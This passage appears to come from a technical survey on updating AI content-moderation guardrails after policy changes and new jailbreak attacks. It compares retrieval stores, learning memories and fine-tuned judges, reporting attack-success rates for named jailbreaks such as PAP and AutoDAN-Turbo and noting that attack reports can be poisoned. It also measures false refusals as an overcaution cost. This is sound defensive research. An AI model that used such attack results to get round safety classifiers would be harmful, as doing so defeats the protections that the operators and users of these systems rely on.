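A policy change is the easiest kind of change to catch because somebody announces it. For example, a clinic could have started checking its entries the day the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance on wellness software. Waiting for complaints works only if the policy has become more lenient, since patients may complain about a refusal but rarely complain about getting an answer.

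Switching to a new embedding model causes problems because each model represents texts differently. Embeddings from different models can't be meaningfully compared, even if they have the same number of dimensions.

People usually have to look for changes in attacks and subject matter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how staff at the security company Sangfor do this for a guardrail in production. Because automatic detection of new attack techniques is unreliable, they collect examples from customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Requests about harmful subjects that the guardrail has never covered are often worded normally, so staff examine groups of similar requests and decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask, or noise.

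### Changing the policy but not the posts

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on a policy change by revising the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in MFO-RedNotes, without altering the posts. The revision follows four exemptions that content-safety experts wrote to simulate a realistic change in a platform's rules:

- **Emotion without hostility**, such as regret over a lost relationship.
- **Constructive views**, such as an account of a man and a woman reaching an understanding.
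- **Legal or safety education** that doesn't refer to real events or public controversies.
- **Factual accounts of one person** that don't generalise to a whole gender.

Each exemption moves posts to a lower risk level, so the experiment tests only a more lenient policy. The scores below are averages over the four risk levels, with precision first and recall second.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy | What the researchers updated |
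|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% | Labels and related data of affected cases |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% | Not stated, though its library was editable |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% | Not stated |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% | Nothing; the examples kept their old labels |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% / 58.8% | 50.3% / 50.1% | Not stated |
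| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% | Unclear whether the prompt included the exemptions |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 13. To judge whether CaseLaw adapts better, it helps to estimate how a system would score if nobody updated it. It would be about as accurate as before on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same. On the other 20%, it would be right only when an old mistake matched the new label. If mistakes fall evenly among the three wrong labels, Class-RAG's recall would drop to about 64% and the fine-tuned model's to about 63%.

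The actual figures were only two to three points higher. The same estimate gives 54% for the unchanged examples, almost exactly the measured result. This suggests that Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model never received the new labels. If so, the experiment compares an updated system with outdated ones. By the same estimate, CaseLaw would have fallen to about 68% without relabelling. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relabelling works for CaseLaw, but weak evidence that it works better than updating the alternatives. Class-RAG might still have performed poorly with the new labels, since its judge rarely changed a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" when researchers reversed its library.

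CaseLaw's averages also obscure a drop in recall on high-risk posts, from 90.1% to 83.8%, while recall on mid-risk posts rose from 81.0% to 85.4%. Some posts that remain high-risk may resemble newly exempt ones, which now count as votes for a lower level.

The researchers also knew exactly which cases the revision affected, because their moderators had given every post both an old and a new label. A platform would not have this information. If the revision affected the same share of the library as of the whole benchmark, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each would need 67 hours to relabel them, plus the time to find them.

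### A new attack, with and without further learning

Choi and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the policy stays the same but attackers change their methods. They built Membrane's memory from five of their six attacks, then sent it a stream of requests. Half were harmless, and the other half were harmful requests that used the sixth attack.

One version of the memory stayed frozen, and the other learned from each test request only after judging it. A model from a different family checked the learning version's verdicts for mistakes. Using the benchmark's correct labels instead changed the final F1 on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points, so the checking model's errors had little effect.

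Each cell in the table gives the rate with the frozen memory, then the rate with the learning memory near the end of the stream.

| Missing attack | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
| PAP | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
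| TAP | 15.9% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 3.6% | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |
| FlipAttack | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8% → 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |

Learning clearly improved F1 in 11 of the 12 streams, all except PAIR on HarmBench. F1 improved most on the persuasion attack PAP, which the frozen memory had handled worst. False refusals also rose in 11 of the 12 streams. The increase was small on HarmBench, but on agent tasks the average rate rose from about 6% to 14%.

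Suppose all 270 of the clinic's harmful requests used a new attack. At the average HarmBench rates, learning would stop about 29 more of them but also refuse about 107 more harmless requests. At the AgentHarm rates, it would stop about 64 more but also refuse about 725 more harmless ones. The clinic might accept the first trade-off but not the second.

The test also made learning easier than it would be in practice by pairing each harmful request with a harmless counterpart, which a working system would have to find or write. The memory also started with only 28 pairs on HarmBench and 8 on AgentHarm, compared with 80 and 32 in the main tests, so part of the gain could come simply from having more entries. But exposure to the actual attack probably helped too. Against PAP on agent tasks, the learning memory finished with an F1 of 73.2, compared with 60.5 for the larger memory in the main tests,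 which had included PAP from the start.

### Updating the store or retraining the judge

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned Membrane's judge, Qwen3-8B, on the interactions from the five known attacks. The results below are for HarmBench.

| System | Learned from the new attack? | Average attack success | False refusals | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen memory | No | 23.5% | 2.5–5.0% | 84.8 |
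| Learning memory | Yes, during the test | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned judge | No | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |

The learning memory had the highest average, although the fine-tuned judge did better on three of the six attacks, including PAP. But only the memory could learn from the new attack. Of the two systems that hadn't seen it, the fine-tuned judge had the higher F1.

It achieved this largely by refusing more requests of every kind. At its rates, the clinic would refuse between 1,700 and 2,000 harmless requests. The fine-tuned judges refused 52.5% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest and 94.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, while Membrane refused 9.1% and 33.5%.

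Retraining doesn't have to raise refusals this much. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of several attacks and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants of each. They compared ways for a defence to use these examples. Fine-tuning the guard model, Llama Guard 2, cut successful attacks by 99.6% for the observed kinds of attack and by 93.6% for altered versions. It beat a guard that received the five most similar stored attacks in its prompt, and it raised refusals of ordinary questions the least.

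Peng and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned guard's blocking threshold to keep its original refusal rate, which probably explains much of the difference from Membrane's fine-tuned judge. They also trained the guard on harmless questions from the same collection they used to measure refusals. The comparison somewhat disadvantages retrieval because the guard had no training in using retrieved examples, unlike Class-RAG's judge, which Chen and colleagues trained to use them.

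With only the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded against the fine-tuned guard. Adding the generated variants reduced this to about 1.3%. An operator could also add such variants to a store, although near-duplicates can distort a vote like CaseLaw's.

Anthropic later adopted the method for its safeguards against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people trying to break an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Splitting by date is a more realistic test of new attacks than splitting at random, though many later prompts may have reused earlier techniques.

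Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but Anthropic says deployment can add days. The technical work is therefore about as fast as a library edit, and a store is faster overall mainly because it is simpler to deploy.

### Retraining with fewer labels

A new policy usually requires new labels, and collecting them can take much longer than training a model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the process at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples. They then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. With repeated corrections, it usually takes several months to get a few thousand good labels.

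Reinforcement learning reduced the number of labels needed. The model writes several answers for each example, and training favours the ones with higher rewards. Sound reasoning was rewarded as well as correct labels, because models rewarded only for the label and format learned to skip the reasoning. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

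On one task, 61 examples gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. The 61 were those on which the untrained model's repeated answers disagreed. Finding such disagreements requires no labels, so after a policy change an operator could ask experts to label only those examples, though Liu and colleagues didn't test a changed policy.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses no human labels for training. Its system starts from a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A language model lists the ways cases can vary, then writes difficult cases near the boundary of the rule, each with an intended label. Another model generates arguments for that label, which two judges assess. If both judges accept the label within two rounds, the system adds the case to the training set. Otherwise, it revises or discards the case. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without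 this checking.

One of the four tasks, recognising health advice, was close to the clinic's problem. The table shows accuracy on human-labelled tests. Each fine-tuned model was trained on 1,000 generated cases.

| Model | Health advice | Privacy rule | Repetition rule | Checking an agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
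| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the small model, but GPT-5-mini with only a prompt did about as well on three of the four tasks, and an operator can update a prompt immediately. On health advice, the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4.1 was about eight of 200 test items, which could be chance. Mazza and Levi didn't test a revised rule. Since their method starts from a written rule, an operator could rewrite the rule and generate new cases, but the clinic's doctors would still have to check that those cases reflect what they meant.

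### When retraining is the better remedy

Retraining suits a new attack that people can apply to many subjects, because it can teach a judge to recognise the method even when the store has no similar request. The operator should vet the reported attacks first, since Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can poison these reports. Retraining also makes sense when the policy is stable and traffic is heavy, because a small trained model doesn't have to search a store or read long retrieved entries.

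Editing the store doesn't always solve the problem. A judge that doesn't reliably apply new permissions may need retraining. Even after relabelling, CaseLaw can't apply a rule that depends on something its extractor doesn't record, such as whether the person asking is a nurse or a patient.

Editing the store is better when the change affects a few subjects, applies to one customer or may soon be reversed. The clinic could also add an entry as a temporary fix and include the new rule in its next training run. Neither remedy is enough when a single failure can do serious harm, because both rely on someone first noticing a failure. Peng and colleagues make this point about rapid response. The clinic therefore needs safeguards for emergencies and suicide risk before the assistant opens to patients.

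### Keeping a store up to date

Experiments support some maintenance practices, while others are only recommendations.

| Practice | What experiments have measured |
|---|---|
| Relabelling cases after a policy change | CaseLaw kept nearly all its accuracy |
| Keeping labels balanced and entries distinct | CaseLaw's F1 fell by about 14 points when the library was badly unbalanced or repetitive |
| Testing for both kinds of error after a change | Several updates raised false refusals, but no experiment measured how many errors such tests prevent |
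| Recording versions, dates and owners | Nothing |
| Finding every case that a rule change affects | Nothing |
| Reviewing entries that no search returns | Nothing |
| Re-embedding the store for a new model | Class-RAG's accuracy depended on the embedding model, but nobody measured a replacement in a working store |

Each entry should have a version number, the date of its last review and an owner responsible for the next review. An entry about a medical device might need review every few months, while one about sleep could wait a year. Lu and colleagues keep versions of label changes and lists of affected cases, which would let a platform reverse a mistaken update.

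To find the cases affected by a rule change, they search the library with example posts and keywords, and moderators inspect the results. They don't report how many cases this misses. A platform could estimate the number by checking a random sample of the cases the search didn't return. If it checked 300 and found none affected, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 320 of 32,000 remaining cases. Recording which rule decided each case would be more reliable, because staff could then look up every case decided under the changed rule.

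The fixed test requests that help catch false entries are also useful after routine updates, provided they include requests the model should answer as well as ones it should refuse. But the tests also go out of date. If the clinic starts to permit explanations of medical test results but keeps the old labels in its tests, the tests will count correct new verdicts as errors. Any validation requests used to set CaseLaw's thresholds need new labels for the same reason.

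An entry that no search returns may be redundant, badly worded, or relevant only in a rare emergency. A short period of traffic isn't enough to tell which. In CaseLaw's validation tests, for example, each case comes up twice on average, but about 5,400 of the 40,000 would never appear even if all were equally likely to come up. The clinic should therefore test an unused entry with a request it ought to match before deciding whether to delete it.

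Rewording an entry requires a new embedding for it, but changing its label does not. Replacing the embedding model requires new embeddings for the whole store. The new model will also produce different similarity scores, so CaseLaw would need to recalculate all 40,000 thresholds, which is harder than computing the embeddings. Lu and colleagues avoid this by keeping their embedding model fixed. A clinic that has to replace its embedding model should build a second index, run both on the same requests and have staff review the verdicts that differ before switching.
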